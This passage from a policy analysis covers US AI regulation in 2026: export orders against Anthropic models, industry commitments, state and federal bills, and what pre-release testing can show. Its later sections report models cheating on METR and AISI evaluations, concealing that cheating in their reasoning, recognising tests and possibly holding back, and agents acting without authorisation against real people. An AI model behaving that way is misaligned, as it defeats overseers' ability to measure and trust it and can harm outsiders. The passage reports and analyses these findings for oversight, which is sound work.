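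The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish a result or even say that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Without more such disclosures, outsiders cannot tell how many developers have taken part or whether officials treated them alike.

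### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the June order, the government used its power outside the voluntary scheme to order Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic shut both models down for everybody that night.

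The directive's legal basis was export control. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", so the directive could apply to a foreign programmer in California. It was the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department did not need the June order to act, and clause 5(a) had left its export powers intact. Clause 3(c) did not protect Anthropic either, because it limits only what section 3 authorises.

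In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had worked with US agencies, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, which together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account in Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past all the safeguards. After the launch, other researchers found the much narrower flaw that alarmed the government.

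The directive did not explain the national-security concern in detail, and Anthropic says that officials gave it only verbal evidence of the flaw. The company argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable, since no developer claims its model resists every jailbreak. The government may have had evidence it could not share, but a rival preparing a launch could not have learned from the directive how to avoid the same treatment.

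The shutdown lasted about two weeks and affected both people who used Anthropic's own website and companies that had built Fable 5 into their software. Some companies had set their software to adopt the newest model automatically, so they had to find every place where it called Fable 5 and switch to something else. A business that has been through this may hesitate to rely on a new American model in its first few weeks, when the developer most needs the income.

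### The limited release of GPT-5.6

With GPT-5.6, officials took the milder step of asking OpenAI to limit the first release. OpenAI did so, which delayed the wider launch. Such a request has no legal force, and the June order could not have given it any, because clause 3(b) only lets developers offer access, and clause 3(c) rules out reading the order as a power to hold back a release.

OpenAI may have agreed with the government. Starting with a small group of customers is a sensible precaution for a model with strong hacking abilities, and the company had commercial reasons to avoid an embarrassing failure. But it would have acted the same way if it had feared an export order. After 12 June, any American company that received such a request knew that the Commerce Department could impose an export order overnight.

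OpenAI's customers had to wait for a new product, whereas Anthropic's lost one they were already using. For a closed model, a private request before launch may well do less damage than an order afterwards. But outsiders cannot judge whether a private request was justified, or whether officials would have asked the same of a company they liked better.

### Licensing without published criteria

In June, Dean Ball complained of a licensing regime without known standards, and he was right at least about the standards. A DMV publishes what a driver has to do to pass its test, but the threshold for a covered model is classified, the framework is private, and the directive against Fable 5 came without written reasons.

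The administration says it has no licensing regime. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, stresses that the order authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance. It describes the president as working "hand-in-hand" with industry and denies that his administration picks winners and losers. When Axios asked about gaps in the framework in September, an official replied that the White House was still working with companies on how to carry out the framework.

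The administration is right on the formal question. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without asking anyone's permission, which it could not have done under a true licensing regime. The government used something closer to a recall power. The practical difference shrinks once developers fear a recall, because their safest course is to find out before launch whether officials will object. Ball's word "licensing" fits that situation fairly well, even though no law requires developers to ask.

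Developers would be better off in some respects under an official licensing system. The FDA must give a drug company reasons for rejecting its product, and it works to published deadlines. The June order gives AI developers neither protection, and clause 5(c) prevents them from using the order itself as grounds for a lawsuit. Export-control decisions are also unusually hard to challenge because Congress exempted most of them from the ordinary rules on judicial review of federal agencies.

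### The Joint Commitment of 29 September 2026

The White House accord is formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia signed it for their companies. They promised four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length.

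Each company first has to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as people intend) during training and deployment. It should monitor for cyber, biological and chemical threats and make sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

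These promises go further than the June framework because they cover training, when a dangerous model may already be running inside the company, and name biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. But they do not include a government test before release. The auditor's task is to assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a developer with weak controls that worked as designed could get a good report.

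The four points also do not require a company to publish the auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, although they promised to meet regularly to develop shared standards. Outside evaluators told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that they already face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest, because no uniform rules govern their dealings with the companies they assess. Under the accord, they would still depend on those companies for work.

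Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but it carries no sanctions. A company that broke it might face bad publicity or the president's anger. It might also face a case for deceptive business practices if it had made specific false claims to customers about its audits. The signatories wrote that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

CNA reported that the companies agreed on deadlines only after the signing. The earliest deadline is at the end of 2026, so there was little compliance to judge by early December. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents with their own models. This is encouraging, but they said it before the signing, so it is weak evidence that the accord changed anything. Meta and Nvidia will find it particularly hard to keep the promise to monitor models during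 deployment, because they cannot see what people do with downloaded weights.

### Voluntary testing under pressure

Government pressure has helped bring the largest American developers of closed models into voluntary testing, and OpenAI held back a model when officials asked it to. Film studios also adopted ratings partly because they feared local censors. But the film industry made its rules public, so an independent producer could read them before deciding whether to apply. An AI developer has to guess what officials want, and its best guide may be its own relationship with the White House.

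That gives an advantage to companies that attend the meetings. A start-up that missed the August meeting is as exposed to export controls as Google but knows much less about how to avoid them. Sacks, who helped to weaken the June order, worries that formal regulation would favour large companies, but informal regulation can favour them too. It also lacks the published exemptions for small developers that Hassabis and Amodei have proposed.

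The Fable 5 case may also discourage the cooperation that a voluntary scheme depends on. Anthropic let government testers examine the model before launch and still lost two weeks of sales. A developer could reasonably conclude that showing officials its model's weaknesses offers little protection and might even give them a reason to act. It could also conclude the opposite, since closer contact with officials might have resolved the disagreement sooner. Developers would be more candid if the government promised that testers would not pass results to export-control officials, but no government is likely to promise that about a serious threat.

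Pressure also works only on companies that need something from the US government. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, has no American defence contracts and does not need the president's goodwill. The administration has considered other measures against Chinese open-weight models, including trade restrictions and an order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted such a model. All of these would apply to particular companies or to access after release, and none would give testers the model beforehand.

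In its response to the shutdown, reproduced in Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted them to do so through a process set out in statute. The company would give up some of the freedom it formally has. In return, it would know the criteria before a launch and could appeal if officials applied them badly.

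## How voluntary schemes become mandatory

Hassabis and Sacks both expect a voluntary test to become compulsory, though Hassabis presents this as a promise and Sacks as a warning. Past schemes have both stayed voluntary and become compulsory. American film ratings have been voluntary for 58 years, while Congress made brokers join FINRA's predecessor after membership had been optional for more than four decades.

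### Why brokers had to join

The Maloney Act of 1938 let brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges form associations to police themselves under SEC supervision. They formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which registered with the SEC in 1939 and became FINRA in 2007. A broker could legally stay out, but the Act let the association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts they gave each other. An outsider therefore paid what an ordinary customer paid and could make little money selling new shares.

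In 1964 Congress gave the SEC power to set standards directly for brokers that had not joined the industry association. Brokers then had to choose between supervision by the association and supervision by the SEC. The SEC had to write rules and carry out inspections for a small group of firms, which duplicated the association's work, so it supported ending the arrangement. In June 1983 Congress amended the Securities Exchange Act to require almost every broker that dealt with the public to join a registered association.

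Some states and cities also tried to give the film industry's ratings legal force, but in 1970 federal courts ruled against two such laws, a Pennsylvania statute and an ordinance in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Films are protected speech, so a legislature cannot simply let a private board decide who may see them, whereas brokers had no comparable right to trade without supervision.

The government was also involved in the brokers' association from the start. Brokers already had to register with the SEC and obey the securities laws, so compulsory membership was one more duty among many. Members also had a stronger reason than film studios to want outsiders brought in. A dishonest broker outside the association could cheat customers and undercut firms that paid to follow its rules, while an unrated film does other studios little harm.

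AI is more like stockbroking in this last respect, because a developer that already pays for testing has a commercial reason to want a law that makes its rivals pay too. OpenAI, which has submitted models voluntarily, urged Congress in September to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI may also think such a law would make people safer. The comparison is less certain on free speech, because American courts have not settled how far releasing a model counts as speech.

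The brokers' history supports Sacks on the direction of change but offers little evidence for either man's view of its speed. Congress made membership mandatory 45 years after the Maloney Act, when most brokers had already joined and few remained to object. A serious AI accident could lead Congress to act much sooner.

### Pressure without a direct legal requirement

A government can get much of the effect of a mandatory testing law by buying only tested products. For years, American defence contractors vouched for their own cybersecurity. Under a rule that took effect in November 2025, the Pentagon is gradually requiring many of them to get a certificate from an outside assessor before they can win a contract. An agency could also refuse to buy an AI model that CAISI had not tested. This would matter to a developer with large government contracts but would hardly affect one that gives its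 weights away.

Liability law can also make an optional certificate valuable. If it gave full immunity from lawsuits, nearly every large developer would want one. A small or uncertain advantage in court might change very little, especially for a company that doubts anyone will sue it.

Insurers have made private testing close to compulsory before. From the 1890s, American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical goods. Building codes and federal workplace rules later required certified equipment in many settings. Fire insurers had seen enough fires to learn which products were dangerous, but an insurer covering an AI developer has few past disasters to learn from and may prefer to exclude the largest potential disasters from the policy.

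Export controls could very quickly turn a voluntary test into a requirement. The Commerce Department could license foreign access only for models that had passed. A developer that could not check its users' citizenship, as Anthropic could not in June, would then effectively have to pass the test to serve Americans as well.

### The state laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law-firm analysis, explains that the laws regulate the auditors. Developers are not required to have audits, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that they are.

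AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair its objectivity, and it must keep its reports for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade, the independent verification organisation (IVO). To earn it, an auditor must show the state that it knows how to assess AI risks and choose suitable ways of measuring them. Neither law requires a test before release or lets the state block a model, and the definition of a covered audit does not distinguish between open and closed models.

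SB 813's liability clause gives developers a reason to get audited. If someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's audit under the bill is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but the phrase is unclear. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers much stronger protection against injury claims, and so more reason to pay for an audit.

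Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the state to carry them out sooner. He also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on placing verifiers inside frontier companies, having them check the companies' safety reports, and requiring a government-verified "kill switch". The order is some of the best recent evidence for Sacks's prediction, because Newsom was considering stricter checks before the state had registered any auditors. But a request for recommendations creates no duty for developers, and Newsom vetoed a broader frontier AI bill in 2024.

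California's main law on frontier developers is SB 53, from 2025. It requires certain companies to report serious incidents and publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit severe risks. They must also explain how they protect *unreleased* weights from theft or tampering. This wording leaves them free to publish weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules on frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws require disclosure but no government test or approval before release, and neither exempts a developer because its weights are open.

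The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) names Illinois's SB 315 and the other two state laws as targets of a federal bill that would stop states from adding their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for frontier models.

### The FRONTIER Act

That federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward in July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

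| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; have an outside audit every year; register; report risks from internal use |
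| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed IVO, which assesses the company continually and reports at least every six months |

The bill requires disclosure and audits but not approval. A developer can publish its report when it releases the model, and nobody has to read the report before then, so no queue could form. An IVO might not have finished examining the model by the time it is released.

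If an IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's release, further development or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

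Anthropic had none of these protections in June. The bill would also make this power the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill might not have prevented the order against Fable 5, because the government could have described its concern about a narrow jailbreak as an ordinary national security matter.

The IVO's standard may be harder to apply than the procedure. A model's safeguards are acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk partly as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. An IVO might have to weigh new medicines against a small chance of an engineered pandemic. Two careful assessors could easily disagree, and a very useful model could pass despite a risk many people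 would reject.

The bill lists publishing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that sold access to a closed model and later published its weights would then need a second public report. An emergency order would generally cover versions made by altering the original weights, but it would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. That group would not obviously include a stranger who had already downloaded a copy.

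### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a U.S. House bill aimed at models already in use. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down. It would not require an audit or test before release. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, such as a system that resisted a shutdown or unintentionally caused at least ten deaths.

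After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to act, and ignoring the order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey while it waited for an answer. If the secretary gave no answer within five days, the request would fail automatically.

The bill covers systems that would cost over $100 million in computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. To be covered, a company must also offer the system through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. A developer that only published weights would probably not be covered, but a large cloud company that sold access to the same model could be. The secretary would have to consider how companies make weights available when updating the definitions,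 so coverage could change without a new law.

### The Senate talks

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Ted Cruz, both Republicans, spent September negotiating with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They considered a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. They also discussed letting the government block unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court, and preventing states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

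Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. That would go further than either House bill by letting government staff examine models directly. But Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", and neither account mentions a separate rule for open weights.

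The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said his committee could not vote on a bill before the election because the two parties had not agreed on one, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Trump had also suggested he would not sign new rules for AI.

### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed when the new members take their seats in January 2027 will lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills.

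Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and add audits of the use of AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The narrower override would remove much of what the original bill offered companies in return for more oversight, a single set of rules.

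Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, has proposed independent audits before release and enforceable safety standards from NIST. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that such ideas will gain momentum but notes that Trump can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to reach a final vote in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have.

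The elections improved the chances of a vote on compulsory audits more than the chances of a law. Cruz told WFTV that he still hopes for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). But on 4 December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on the main ideas for a bill or on whether it should override state laws.

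Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours. The companies can decline, but from January the same Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas.

The states may also push Congress towards a law. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that state legislation had made her more optimistic about a federal deal. AI companies that want uniform rules need a federal statute, because agreeing on a private standard doesn't exempt them from state safety laws. Film studios, by contrast, could set up national ratings without Congress.

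### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a system between a government examiner and an industry body. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident, and license private companies to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these private regulators but could choose which. The regulators would design their own tests and compete for customers, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed its targets.

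Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the technical staff and speed to regulate AI directly. A private regulator could pay engineers more, and it could win customers by finding a cheaper test that worked as well. Developers might pick the most lenient regulator, so Hadfield and Clark would have the government watch the results.

That answer works better for frequent harms than for rare ones. A government can count crashes of self-driving cars and see within a year or two which regulator's clients have too many. It can't use this method for an AI-assisted pandemic, because a regulator with useless tests might have a perfect record until one happened. The government would have to judge the tests themselves, which requires the expertise it was assumed to lack.

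SB 813 creates a small part of such a market. California will approve private verifiers that can use different methods, but no developer has to hire one. The state assesses each verifier's expertise without setting a safety target for its clients.

The original FRONTIER Act is much closer to what Hadfield and Clark propose. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO, and each IVO would propose its own methods. The government would revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, though the IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored adequate advice. The hiring requirement would begin no sooner than a year after the government licensed an IVO able to take on a client, so slow licensing could postpone it.

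The licence would be the main check on an IVO's work, because the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protection might persuade cautious firms to become IVOs, but it removes one of the financial reasons to be thorough. Only a handful of companies would be large enough to need an IVO, so each IVO would also depend heavily on a few clients.

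## What a test before release can and cannot show

A standards body, a licensed private verifier and a federal agency would all have to test models, probably with much the same methods. Cyberattack tests are the best example, because testers can simulate attacks fairly realistically and have published detailed results.

### From a danger to a set of tasks

Testers start by choosing a danger and working out how a model might contribute to it. "Cyberattacks" is too vague to test, but "taking over a company's network without human help" is specific enough to turn into tasks. Some dangers, such as biological weapons, are too risky to reproduce, but testers can set harmless tasks that need similar knowledge or look for simpler abilities that should appear earlier. Looking for simpler abilities works only if they appear early enough for somebody to notice and act before the dangerous ones do.

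Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability in two ways. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also uses simulated networks, in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

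A model may do poorly on a test only because the testers used it badly, so testers try to get its best performance. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving the model tools such as a web browser, allowing many attempts where a real attacker would have them, and reading the records of failed runs to find and fix trivial causes. Results also depend on the computing budget. AISI let each run of "The Last Ones" use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so someone with a larger budget could probably have got better results from it.

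### Ability and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do with few or no safeguards. A safeguards test measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from the model that customers will use. Testers need a different version of the model for each test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR both the final model and a "railfree" one.

A model can fail a test of dangerous capabilities but pass a test of safeguards, or the reverse. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), but it released them because it judged that their safeguards reduced those risks enough. A small, old model that never refuses anything would fail any safeguards test, but it may be able to give very little dangerous help.

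Combining the two results in a single score would hide this difference. The results can also go out of date at different speeds. A new jailbreak can invalidate a safeguards result within days, as happened with Fable 5, while the model's underlying ability stays the same.

Testers can estimate what a model can do, but setting a pass mark is a political decision about how much danger the public should accept. OpenAI's internal framework avoids a simple pass or fail by requiring stronger safeguards as a model's abilities reach higher levels. An outside examiner could do the same, but it would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

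The report should state which version the testers used, with what tools and budget, and how many times they ran each task. It should also describe how the test differed from real life. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

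### What ten runs can show

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The success rate seems to have doubled, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model would succeed over many runs.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to show this uncertainty. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* runs, the 95% interval is:

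(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

The 95% Wilson interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is about 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap widely. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in total across their 20 runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

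The newer version is probably better, because it also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 runs, which the earlier version never did. But these results cannot show how much better it is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between completion rates of 30% and 60%, testers would need about 40 runs of each version. At 100 million tokens a run, that could take 4 billion tokens per version for a single task.

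An examiner who only wants to know whether the danger exists needs less precision. Even if the true success rate were 11%, an attacker who could try ten times would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that failures have no consequences, but on a real network a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

Safeguards need much more testing, because the examiner is trying to show that they almost never fail. Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and none succeeds. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result (0.97<sup>100</sup>). So the testers cannot confidently rule out a 3% success rate, at which 10,000 similar attempts by the public would succeed about 300 times. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000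 attempts without a success.

Even if 3,000 attacks fail in testing, that is little evidence that a different kind of attack would fail. Real attackers learn from what fails, and once one finds a method that works, others can copy it.

### Cheating

These calculations also assume that testers can tell a success from a failure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often broke the rules of a task or exploited faults in the test, and METR detected more of this than in any public model it had tested in the same way. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

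| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Every way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out these attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative to METR.

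METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This main conclusion may well be right, but METR, an independent examiner, based it partly on the developer's own numbers.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked attempted to cheat in some of AISI's cyber tests. The analysis covered 475 runs of each of five models, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which would be about 67 of its 475 runs. AISI counts any action outside the rules as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Its automated monitor may have missed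 some cases.

Testers cannot reliably detect cheating just by asking the model. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI's staff therefore read the records of runs before publishing a capability result. They say that, to the best of their knowledge, undetected cheating has not affected any of their published results. AISI warns that faster releases could leave too little time for this checking.

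The tests can also be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber test in July 2026 in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. A national examiner would run many such tests, so it would need very good security.

### Models that recognise tests

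Cheating on a test usually makes a model look more capable than it is. A model that recognises a test and holds back would look less capable than it is, which is the worse error in a review before release. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that such a model could reach the public without the safeguards and monitoring it needs. A model might also behave well during a test and then act differently once a company gave it access to important systems.

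METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. That makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Sol hid any ability.

METR took some comfort from Sol's obvious misbehaviour, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR says it might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A sceptic could object that this fear is impossible to disprove, since good and bad behaviour both count as warnings. METR answers that outsiders could investigate, but only with deep access to the developer's internal systems; another month of testing the finished model would not settle the question.

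### What fits into 30 days

The 30 days in Hassabis's plan would give many testers much more time than they get now. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some have days instead of weeks. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which takes its dates from developers' reports. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken significant time.

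A month is long enough for a serious investigation. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a one-month window. Later in the year, according to METR's *Updates*, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new ones.

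But the examiner would have to build most of its tests before the month began, and it could run out of difficult ones. AISI has only six narrow cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the newer Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so those tasks can no longer measure how much better the next model is. Some tests would probably take longer than a month, such as a trial comparing how well volunteers do laboratory work with and without a model.

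Access matters as much as time. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection with a usage limit, so they cannot run enough tests before the release. They could learn less from thirty days on such a connection than from one week of unrestricted use. A law that set the length of a review would also need to specify how much access the examiner gets.

### Changes after the test

The two versions of Mythos Preview show how quickly a test result can become outdated. AISI points out that its estimate of what frontier models can do may change with a later version of the same model. A rule that required a new test only when a developer announced a new model would not require one for that later version.

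Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous as people build better software around it. A company might test a model as an assistant that answers questions and later let it run for days with access to a corporate network. The Council on Foreign Relations article concludes that certifying a system once does not work if the system changes between measurements. AISI has suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life, when there is reason to expect the risk has grown. But an examiner might never hear about changes people make to an open-weight model after downloading it.

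### Who is independent enough to judge

In September 2026, Amodei suggested METR as an example of an outside evaluator that could work inside AI companies. Sacks replied the next day, in a post that Townhall reproduces, that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He also objected to letting the same evaluators police Anthropic's competitors. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

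Sacks has a point about METR's staff. METR employs former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. One evaluator in METR's November review of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, according to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

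The evidence about investors is weaker. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats a claim that money from Dustin Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic, reaches METR through foundations. Protos says it has not checked this claim. Moskovitz says a foundation holds all his Anthropic shares and he gets no personal benefit from them.

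METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published that finding, but one critical review cannot show whether METR would be equally firm if its verdict could block a release.

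METR's dependence on developers for access may be a bigger problem than its social ties. Its report on Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Gyges similarly points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR.

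Congress could fix much of this by guaranteeing an examiner access and the right to publish its conclusions, with exceptions for dangerous details and trade secrets. Staff ties between examiners and developers would be harder to remove. Bak-Coleman criticises a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, because it covers evaluators' current jobs with the developer but not recent jobs or pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Barring people from examining a company for four years after leaving it would make bias less likely, but it would also exclude some of the few people who know how to do the work.

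Other evaluators have different conflicts of interest. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but says pooled or government funding would be better. The auditor AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Government testers such as CAISI don't need fees from developers, but they answer to politicians who may favour some companies.

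Mandatory testing would make Sacks's objection about competitors more serious. A developer can now decline to work with METR, but if testing by a single examiner were mandatory, it could not avoid staff it considered too close to a rival. It would at least need the right to request different staff and to appeal to someone else.

### Grades, passes and conditions

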